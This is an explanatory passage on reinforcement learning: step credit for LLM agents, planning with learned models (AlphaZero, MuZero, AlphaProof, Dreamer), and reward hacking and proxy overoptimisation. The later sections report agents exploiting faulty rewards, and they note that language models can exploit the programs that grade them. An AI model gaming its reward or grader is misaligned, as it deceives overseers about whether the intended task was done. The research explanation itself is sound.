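*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to estimate the left-hand side. Its method, HCAPO, gives the model the successful outcome and computes the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. HCAPO divides each of these probabilities by their average over the episode instead of by the action's original probability, so the result only approximates the ratio. The extra computation took about 8% of training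 time. With a seven-billion-parameter model, HCAPO's success rate was 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 66.1%. The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the right-hand side instead. It merges identical states across eight attempts at a task to form a graph, then uses repeated backups to calculate the chance of success from each state. An action's credit is the change in the logarithm of this chance, and the method adds that credit to GRPO's advantage. The calculation takes less than a thousandth of the training time. The method assumes that actions have no random effects and that the chance of success depends only on the current state.

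The table shows their success rates. GraphGPO, another 2026 method, uses a similar graph but gives credit for getting closer to the goal along the shortest known path.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| GiGPO | 89.5% | 93.8% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
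| GraphGPO | 91.0% | 94.1% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement over GRPO comes from having some form of step credit. The newer methods differ much less from each other, and GraphHCA and GraphGPO score almost the same on WebShop. The HCAPO figures are the ones Tan and colleagues published, so they probably don't come from a new training run. In a more controlled test on ALFWorld with the smaller model, Zhu and colleagues changed only the backup. Averaging over the actions taken in the attempts gave 95.7% success, and using only the best next state gave 90.1%.

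### Credit in open-ended searches

ALFWorld and WebShop suit these methods because different attempts often reach identical states. This probably happens less often when an agent searches a large collection of documents, which is the kind of task *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests. When the agent runs out of space for its history, it writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that provided important evidence. The program then looks for similar turns in other attempts at the same question. A turn gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cited it, and an extra penalty if only failed attempts cited it.

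BrowseComp-Plus contains questions that require several searches in a fixed collection, and GAIA tests research on the web. In the table, SUPO also writes summaries but gives every turn the same credit. ECHO credits turns that the agent chose to keep in successful attempts.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 32B model | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B model | GAIA, Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 23.4% |
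| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% | 34.3% |
| GiGPO | 38.2% | 26.1% | 13.3% |
| SUPO | 36.9% | 32.1% | 27.2% |
| ECHO | 41.4% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% | 39.2% |

SUPO is the fairest comparison because it also uses summaries, which account for some of the gain over GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus. Self-Credit beats SUPO by 10.1 and 8.5 points there. The test has only 83 questions, so each one counts for 1.2 points, although Yin and colleagues averaged the results over three seeds. Choosing the cited turns at random lowered accuracy to 38.6% for the larger model and 32.5% for the smaller one, which suggests that the agent's own citations are informative. Removing the penalty for turns cited only in failures lowered it more, to 34.9% and 26.5%, and the smaller model kept searching without settling on an answer.

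GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter model and much worse on GAIA, so step credit isn't always better than none. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that researchers increasingly use step-by-step signals both to train agents and to evaluate them. If training and evaluation rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, an agent can seem to improve without completing more tasks.

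## Learning from reward and planning with a model compared

To plan, an agent needs a model of the environment and a way to score the outcomes it predicts. It can learn from reward without either, but it has to play episodes. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent uses its episodes to learn a model and then plans with it. The agent that opens the lock in 11 episodes on average does this on a small scale, because its record of which buttons spoil the track is a partial model.

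| | Planning with given rules | Planning with a learned model | Learning from scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent needs | the rules and the reward | episodes with states it can recognise | episodes and their scores |
| First episode that opens the lock, on average | 1st | 11th | 1,048,576th |
| The same, after every right button changes | 1st | 21st | about the 10²⁶th |

A learned model gets more out of each episode because every step is evidence about the rules, even when the final score is 0.

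The approaches also differ in when they compute. A learner does nearly all its computation during training, and afterwards picks an action by looking it up in a table or running a network once. A planner can also compute its choices in advance by backward induction, but in a large problem it has to search again at every decision.

### When the goal changes

The last row of the table shows what happens when someone swaps the right and wrong buttons at all 20 stages. A planner that receives the new rules repeats its 78 evaluations and opens the lock on the next attempt. If an agent with a learned model knows that each stage has exactly one right button, it corrects one stage per failed episode and succeeds after 20 failures.

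The learner's stored values are now all wrong, and only new scores can correct them. Suppose it uses full-return updates with a step size of 0.1, and presses the higher-rated button except for one press in ten, which it makes at random. Its estimate for the old first button falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, but always stays above the new button's estimate of 0. To score again, it has to press the lower-rated button at every stage. It has a 5% chance of doing so at each one, so it scores about once in 10²⁶ episodes, and would do far better to erase its table and start again. One-step Q-learning recovers faster, because the later stages of the clean track still have high estimates that lead the agent back to it.

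Small changes are much less of a problem. If only the twentieth button changes, the full-return learner finds the new one after about 53 episodes on average.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting on stored values or on knowledge of consequences. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill after they ate pellets away from the lever, until those rats refused the pellets. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

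Once the pellets have become unpleasant, a rat that expects the lever to deliver them should press less. A rat that has only a stored value for pressing should keep pressing, because it hasn't pressed the lever since then. The lever must deliver no pellets during the test, or the second rat could learn the lower value of pressing from the pellets it receives.

In one of Adams's experiments, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain both plans and stores values, and relies on whichever method is more certain at the time. The effect of long training is less clear in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it.

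The same test can be applied to the lock. Suppose the score now depends only on the track at stage 20, with 1 for the spoiled track and 0 for the clean one. The agent practises from stage 20 alone until it learns this, and then starts an episode from the beginning. A planner computes that it should leave the clean track, and scores 1. A one-step Q-learner has the correct values for stage 20, but its estimates for the first nineteen stages are out of date, so it presses the nineteen buttons that keep it on the clean track and scores 0.

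Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent searches ahead when it acts. A Q-learner could pass if it repeated its updates on stored steps before the test, carrying the new values back to stage 1. Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, does something similar with steps generated by a learned model. An agent could also pass by using the successor representation, in which it stores how often it expects to reach each later state and multiplies these numbers by the new rewards. This method wouldn't work if the rules changed.

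Learning from scores can also teach a network something about the rules. Wang and colleagues trained small networks on a graph of block arrangements whose links are legal moves. The networks trained with reinforcement learning represented these links better than one trained only on example paths, which tended to miss rare moves.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The most successful game programs plan and learn at the same time. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with random weights and the rules of Go. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, training repeats four steps:

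1. Before each move in a game against itself, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. The probabilities p direct the search towards likely moves, and v takes the place of random playouts.
2. The program chooses its move using the search probabilities π, which depend on how often the search tried each move.
3. When the game ends, the program records the result z for each position, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
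4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

The last step minimises

(z − v)² − the sum over moves of π · log p + c · (the sum of the squared weights)

where the final term discourages large weights. For example, suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 960 of its 1,600 simulations on it. If π is simply the share of simulations, the training target is 60%. In later games, the search starts with a higher probability for that move and can spend its effort on what comes after it.

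The loop also makes credit assignment easier. Each move has a training target from its own search as well as from the final result, so the program can learn to avoid a bad move even if it won the game.

Rewards aren't rare either, because every game has a winner. When two equally strong players meet, each result provides about one bit of information, even if both play at random. The lock has no opponent, so the same loop would make no progress at first.

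After playing 4.9 million games in three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A larger network then trained for 40 days. The table shows its rating with and without search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |
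| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without any search, the network was nearly as strong as the program that beat the European champion. Search added 2,130 rating points. If the rating formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. In *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a later reimplementation, doubling the number of simulations still added about 200 points to the final model's rating.

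AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Because chess games can end in a draw, its network predicts the expected result, counting a draw as 0.

### MuZero learns the model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaces the rules in all three roles with a learned model, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One network turns the current observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts the move probabilities and value from any hidden state. MuZero still learns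 from real games, and it still gets the legal moves for its current position.

MuZero's three networks are trained together on sequences of five actions, only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities accurately, so the hidden state doesn't have to describe the board. The model also doesn't have to predict irrelevant details, such as the background of a video game. But this probably makes MuZero less flexible when the goal changes, because its model may lack details that matter only for the new goal.

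MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero. It also played 57 Atari games, where earlier planning methods had done poorly. After 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, a version designed to reuse old experience reached a median score of 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent with the same amount of experience.

These agents differed in other ways, so Schrittwieser and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison on one game, Ms. Pac-Man. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same but replaced training from search with Q-learning. The Q-learning version improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

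### AlphaProof and its successors

In formal mathematics, an agent has exact rules but can't list its possible actions. In the language Lean, for example, proofs consist of steps called tactics, and a program checks each one. The state is the list of statements still to prove, and an action is any text that might be a valid tactic.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's method. The model proposes tactics, the search explores their consequences in Lean, and the system trains on every finished proof. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system trained on millions of problems. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems and another program solved a fourth, for a combined 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People had translated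 the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) is an open system whose search mostly follows AlphaProof's. A tactic can split a statement into several parts, such as the two halves of a proof by induction, and the agent must prove all of them. It is rewarded only when it finishes a proof, and the reward is −d, where d is the proof's depth. If one half needs two more steps in a row and the other needs five, the split leads to a reward of −6. This favours short proofs and splits that divide the work evenly. More often, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes, the reward in theorem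 proving depends only on whether the proof is complete.

To deal with rare rewards, NanoProof makes a few attempts at each training theorem, then spends less time on those it has never proved and those it proves every time. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 50.8% of a standard set of competition problems, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power.

Large language models that write whole proofs have done much better on the same problems, and one called Seed-Prover solved 99.6% of them. Kripner and Straka argue that this doesn't settle whether search is worthwhile, because nobody has compared the two approaches using equal amounts of computing. Two newer systems solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

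AlphaProof became one tool within a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave the full system 353 open problems from a collection started by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine. A language model drafts a proof with gaps, and AlphaProof tries to fill them. Lean only checks whether a proof is complete, so other language models compare and rank unfinished drafts, which gives the search some guidance before it finds a complete proof.

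A much simpler agent, in which a language model revises its proof after each error message from Lean, later solved the same nine problems without AlphaProof, though it cost more on the harder ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained systems towards simple loops like this as language models improve. However, they tested the simpler agent only on problems the full system had already solved, so they don't know how many of the 353 it would have solved by itself.

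### Dreamer: practising in a learned model

An agent can also use a learned model to generate training data instead of searching before each action. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer 3, which learns a model from its own experience. Starting from situations it has encountered, it simulates 16 steps ahead with the model and trains a policy and a critic on the results. The critic estimates the rewards beyond the sixteenth step. When the agent acts, it uses the policy directly, without lookahead.

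Dreamer 3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks.

Dreamer 4 practised without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a model of the game on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They first taught the policy to imitate the recordings, then improved it with reinforcement learning inside the model. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes in the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

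If the goal changes, an agent like this has to practise again, but it can practise in its model without collecting new experience. This would be particularly useful for robots, whose early mistakes can be dangerous or expensive.

Two 2026 papers build on Dreamer. *DiffDreamer* combines a learned model with a physics simulator to train fast-flying drones. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* adds an estimate of how far the agent should rely on its model's predictions. In one maze, an agent with this addition reached the goal at step 190, compared with step 362 for plain Dreamer 3.

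### How errors in a model grow

A learned model's mistakes build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it gets all of a 1,000-step episode right only 0.004% of the time.

When the predictions are numbers, such as a robot's position, the result also depends on whether the environment magnifies small differences. Suppose each prediction adds an error of e and multiplies the existing error by L. After k steps, the total is

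e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With e = 0.01, the error after k = 20 steps is 0.09 if L = 0.9, 0.2 if L = 1, and 0.57 if L = 1.1. After 100 steps, it is 0.1 if L = 0.9 and more than 1,300 if L = 1.1.

Planning makes this worse because a planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, which may be high only because the model is wrong. If a planner compares a thousand plans that are all worth 0.5, and its predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction will be about 0.82. With a million plans, it will be about 0.99, although every plan is still worth 0.5. Q-learning has the same upward bias, but here a more thorough search increases it.

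Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well as the real rules, even when searches took a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and scores fell slightly beyond that. They suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari, which might explain the difference.

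An agent that tries its plans in the real environment can discover these mistakes and correct its model. Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings, so it includes several precautions. Its model trains on both ordinary and successful play, but learns how the game responds only from the ordinary recordings, so that it won't be too optimistic. Training also adds a little noise to the earlier frames the model sees, which makes it less sensitive to its own mistakes, and penalises the policy for moving far from human behaviour.

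People could complete 14 of the 16 tasks they tried inside the model, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason, and the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds.

### The case for experience and the case for planning

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, partly because human data is limited. In fields such as maths and science, AI developers have already used much of the best material, and that material doesn't contain new discoveries. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more. Silver and Sutton also think rewards should come from measurable results, such as exam scores or a patient's heart rate, because a person who judges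 an idea in advance may reject one that would have worked.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that learning from reward takes far too many trials, many of which would be dangerous in the real world. A reward is a single number, so it gives an agent much less to learn from than predicting what it will see next. He therefore wants agents to learn a model mostly by observation, then choose actions by searching for the plan that best meets objectives written by their designers. The designers could include safety limits in these objectives and change them without retraining the model, but a badly written objective would misdirect every plan. As *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* explains, LeCun's models predict an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel, so they can ignore unpredictable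 details.

The two proposals overlap. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to plan with learned models, and LeCun's design also includes a critic that learns to predict future costs. They disagree mainly about whether an agent should act on habits and values shaped by past rewards or on objectives it consults each time it acts.

Learning from reward has worked best where attempts are quick and a program can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. LeCun's argument for planning with a model is stronger for robots, where attempts are slow and can cause damage. In 2025, Meta's V-JEPA 2 gave his approach some support. After learning from internet video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories, without any reward. But the tasks were short, and the researchers had to provide pictures of intermediate goals for the longer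 ones.

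## What optimisation does with an error in the reward

An agent learns from the reward it receives, which may not match what its designers want. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

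The points were a proxy reward, meaning the reward that the agent optimises, as distinct from what its designers want. Reward hacking means gaining reward through an error in it without doing what the designers intended. The learning algorithm worked as it should, because circling in the lagoon earned more points than finishing the course could. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't derived from a potential function.

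### A fault in the lock

In the twenty-stage lock, a learner can easily end up with such an error. Suppose a bug in the scoring program also gives a score of 1 to any episode that begins with three wrong presses, whatever the agent presses afterwards. The state must then also record whether the agent has triggered the bug or still can. Random play triggers the bug once in 8 episodes and opens the lock once in 1,048,576, so it scores through the bug 131,072 times as often as it opens the lock.

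If the agent averages its scores under random play, the wrong first press gets a value of 1/4 and the right one 1/524,288. A policy gradient also favours the wrong press. With a step size of 1, the first score from the bug raises the probability of each wrong press from 0.5 to 0.62, which makes the right first press less likely and nearly doubles the chance of triggering the bug again, from 12.5% to 24%. By the time the agent triggers the bug in 99% of episodes, it opens the lock about once in 157 million episodes, 150 times less often than when it pressed buttons at random. It also has nothing to gain from changing, since no policy can score more than 1.

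When the intended reward is rare, an agent will usually learn to exploit easily found errors in the reward first, because it can only reinforce behaviour it has tried. But an agent that already presses the right button 90% of the time opens the lock in 12% of episodes and triggers the bug in only 0.1%, so most of its rewards come from doing what the designers wanted. Pretrained language models are in a similar position on many tasks, although they too can find faults in the programs that grade them.

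### The same fault in a planner

A planner optimises the error too. With the faulty scoring rule, backward induction gives both first buttons a value of 1, so the planner may choose either. If the bug scored 1.01, the planner would choose the bug every time. A thorough search can also find a fault so rare that a learner would probably never come across it.

The planner, by contrast, applies a written reward function to outcomes it has predicted. Before the agent presses anything, someone can list the 131,073 sequences that score 1 and see that only one of them opens the lock. Once they correct the function, the planner can recalculate.

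People can read a reward rule and still miss an error in it. The scoring in CoastRunners was simple, but OpenAI had assumed that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The mistake became obvious only from the agent's behaviour on that particular course. If the reward is itself a neural network, there is no short rule to read.

### When the reward signal is corrupted

A learner has only the reward signal it receives, which can be wrong even if the designers chose the right reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. A robot that learns from the sensor has an incentive to stand in the shower. A planner that scores plans by how clean it predicts the house will be has no such incentive, but one that predicts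 and maximises the sensor's readings has the same problem as the learner.

Everitt and colleagues give each state a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and measure how much less true reward an agent collects than the best possible policy would. They prove that, without assumptions about how the observed reward is corrupted, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible. The proof pairs each environment with a second one in which a true reward of R becomes 1 − R and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent receives the same observations in both environments, so it acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both.

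The problem remains even when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can move to any state and stay there. With 100 such states, an agent that maximises the observed reward can lose 0.99 per step. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one can lose just as much, because it may settle on a corrupt state and never see anything that contradicts the reward it observes there.

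This happens because an ordinary learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state. Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. But if the agent can observe both rewards from each state, and the observations agree, they must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states and taking a majority vote. One observation from a state known not to be corrupt is also enough. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot what standing in the shower is worth.

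This works for faulty sensors but not for a mistake that is the same in every state, as the bug in the lock's scoring program would be.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise regardless of how the agent optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

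One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning both of the other rooms. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable. It gives no reward for the kitchen, but it never gives a worse result a higher reward than a better one.

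Even this proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on average under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the policy that is better under the proxy is worse under the true reward.

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy improves one and worsens the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest when the agent can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick with it. If two unhackable rewards both distinguish between policies, they must agree on a best policy and a worst one, and mixing these two in different proportions gives every value in between. Any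 other policy therefore has the same value as one mixture under the first reward and as one under the second. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable.

The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But with a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither a copy of the true reward nor a constant. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

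The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because it ranks solving climate change below washing a plate, though no dishwashing robot is likely to find that policy. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily lead to hacking. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show how often agents exploit their proxies.

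*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. Given a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earned. The correlation depends on the policy. On the faulty lock, the correlation between the score and actually opening the lock is about 0.003 under random play, but 0.995 for the agent that is right 90% of the time.

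### How the true reward rises and then falls

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model optimises such a proxy harder and harder. Checking against human judgement at every stage would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers.

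They measured how far the policy had moved with the KL divergence. This takes the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under the new policy than under the original one, averaged over the new policy's answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

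In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas, the gold reward first rises with d and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and falls to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. In general, best-of-n peaks at half the distance at which its gain falls to zero, and reinforcement learning peaks at about 37% of its own zero-gain distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

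Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so only half of the apparent improvement is real, but the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because the policy starts writing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

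Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall. A larger policy didn't make it come sooner, although the experiments covered only two policy sizes. The experiments also left out the error that arises when people's choices between answers don't reflect what they want.

Later work supports the rise and fall of these curves more strongly than it supports the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold reward, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

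Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√ min( log M, K )

If the amount of data limits the gain, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. The formula also suggests stopping optimisation when K reaches log M, because going further brings no more benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6, and the limit on K should be lower if only some of the comparisons are relevant to each prompt.

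Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fit about as well. They only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. Nobody has yet tested the rule by training a policy or with human preferences.

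### Sudden failures in more capable agents

The decline in true reward can also be abrupt. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with networks of different sizes. With five of the nine rewards, agents with larger networks earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

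In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a side road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks learn to stop their cars before the junction. The many cars on the highway then keep moving quickly, which raises the average speed, but the stopped cars never complete their journeys.

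Tests with the smaller networks would have given little warning, because those networks learned a qualitatively different policy. Checking whether the two rewards usually agree would not have been enough either, because Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between them in most cases.

But a more capable agent doesn't always do worse under a faulty reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. Together with Gao and colleagues' result for two policy sizes, this suggests that the effect of capability depends on whether a more capable agent can exploit the error in a way that a weaker one can't.

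*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives conditions under which almost any reward based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. It also shows that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This is consistent with the pattern in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments are not evidence that real environments meet the paper's conditions.

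### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that under a policy gradient, some errors in the reward hardly matter and others speed up learning, so designers may not need to remove every error.

An error in an output's reward has little effect if the policy is very unlikely to produce that output, because an output's influence on the gradient is proportional to its probability. The lock's bug is disastrous for a random player but nearly harmless for an agent that is right 99% of the time at every stage, since that agent makes three wrong presses in a row only once in a million episodes. An error also tends to be harmless if it gives a poor output a score that is still below the policy's current average, since training still makes that output less likely.

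The more surprising case is an error in scoring an output that is fairly good but not the best. In one of their simulations, the best output scores 1, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and all the others score −1. If the mediocre output is much more likely at first, the policy concentrates on it, and the best output becomes even rarer. Shang and colleagues proved that this can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, the policy moves directly to the best one.

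The proof assumes a simple policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, but training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO produced a similar effect. Each answer had to meet two requirements. When one was much easier for the model than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both scoring rules usually worked. In other cases, partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing scoring failed.

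Counting a reward model's mistakes is therefore a poor way to judge it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. A measure that ignores probably harmless mistakes usually predicted the results better than a full count did, but its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4.

### Limiting how far the agent optimises

If no proxy is perfect, one option is to optimise it less. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and maximise

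average proxy reward − λ · KL divergence from the trusted policy

The best policy for this objective multiplies the trusted policy's probability of each episode by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. On the faulty lock with λ = 0.217, a score of 1 rather than 0 multiplies an episode's probability by 100 before rescaling. The table shows the effect for two trusted policies.

| Trusted policy | Opens the lock, before | Triggers the bug, before | Opens the lock, after | Triggers the bug, after |
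|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random presses | 0.0001% | 12.5% | 0.0007% | 93% |
| Right 90% of the time | 12% | 0.1% | 93% | 0.8% |

The penalty doesn't change the ratio of intended to unintended successes, because both receive a reward of 1. It therefore works well if the trusted policy already prefers the intended solution, but does little otherwise.

The penalty can also fail if the proxy occasionally scores an answer far too high. Suppose the trusted policy writes a worthless answer once in a billion attempts, and the proxy scores it at a million. Writing it once in a thousand attempts instead adds 1,000 to the average reward but only about 0.013 to the KL divergence, and the other 99.9% of the policy's answers stay as they were. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when very large errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a policy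 can get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original. With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty leads to real improvement. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, and a score that can only be 0 or 1 can't have errors this large.

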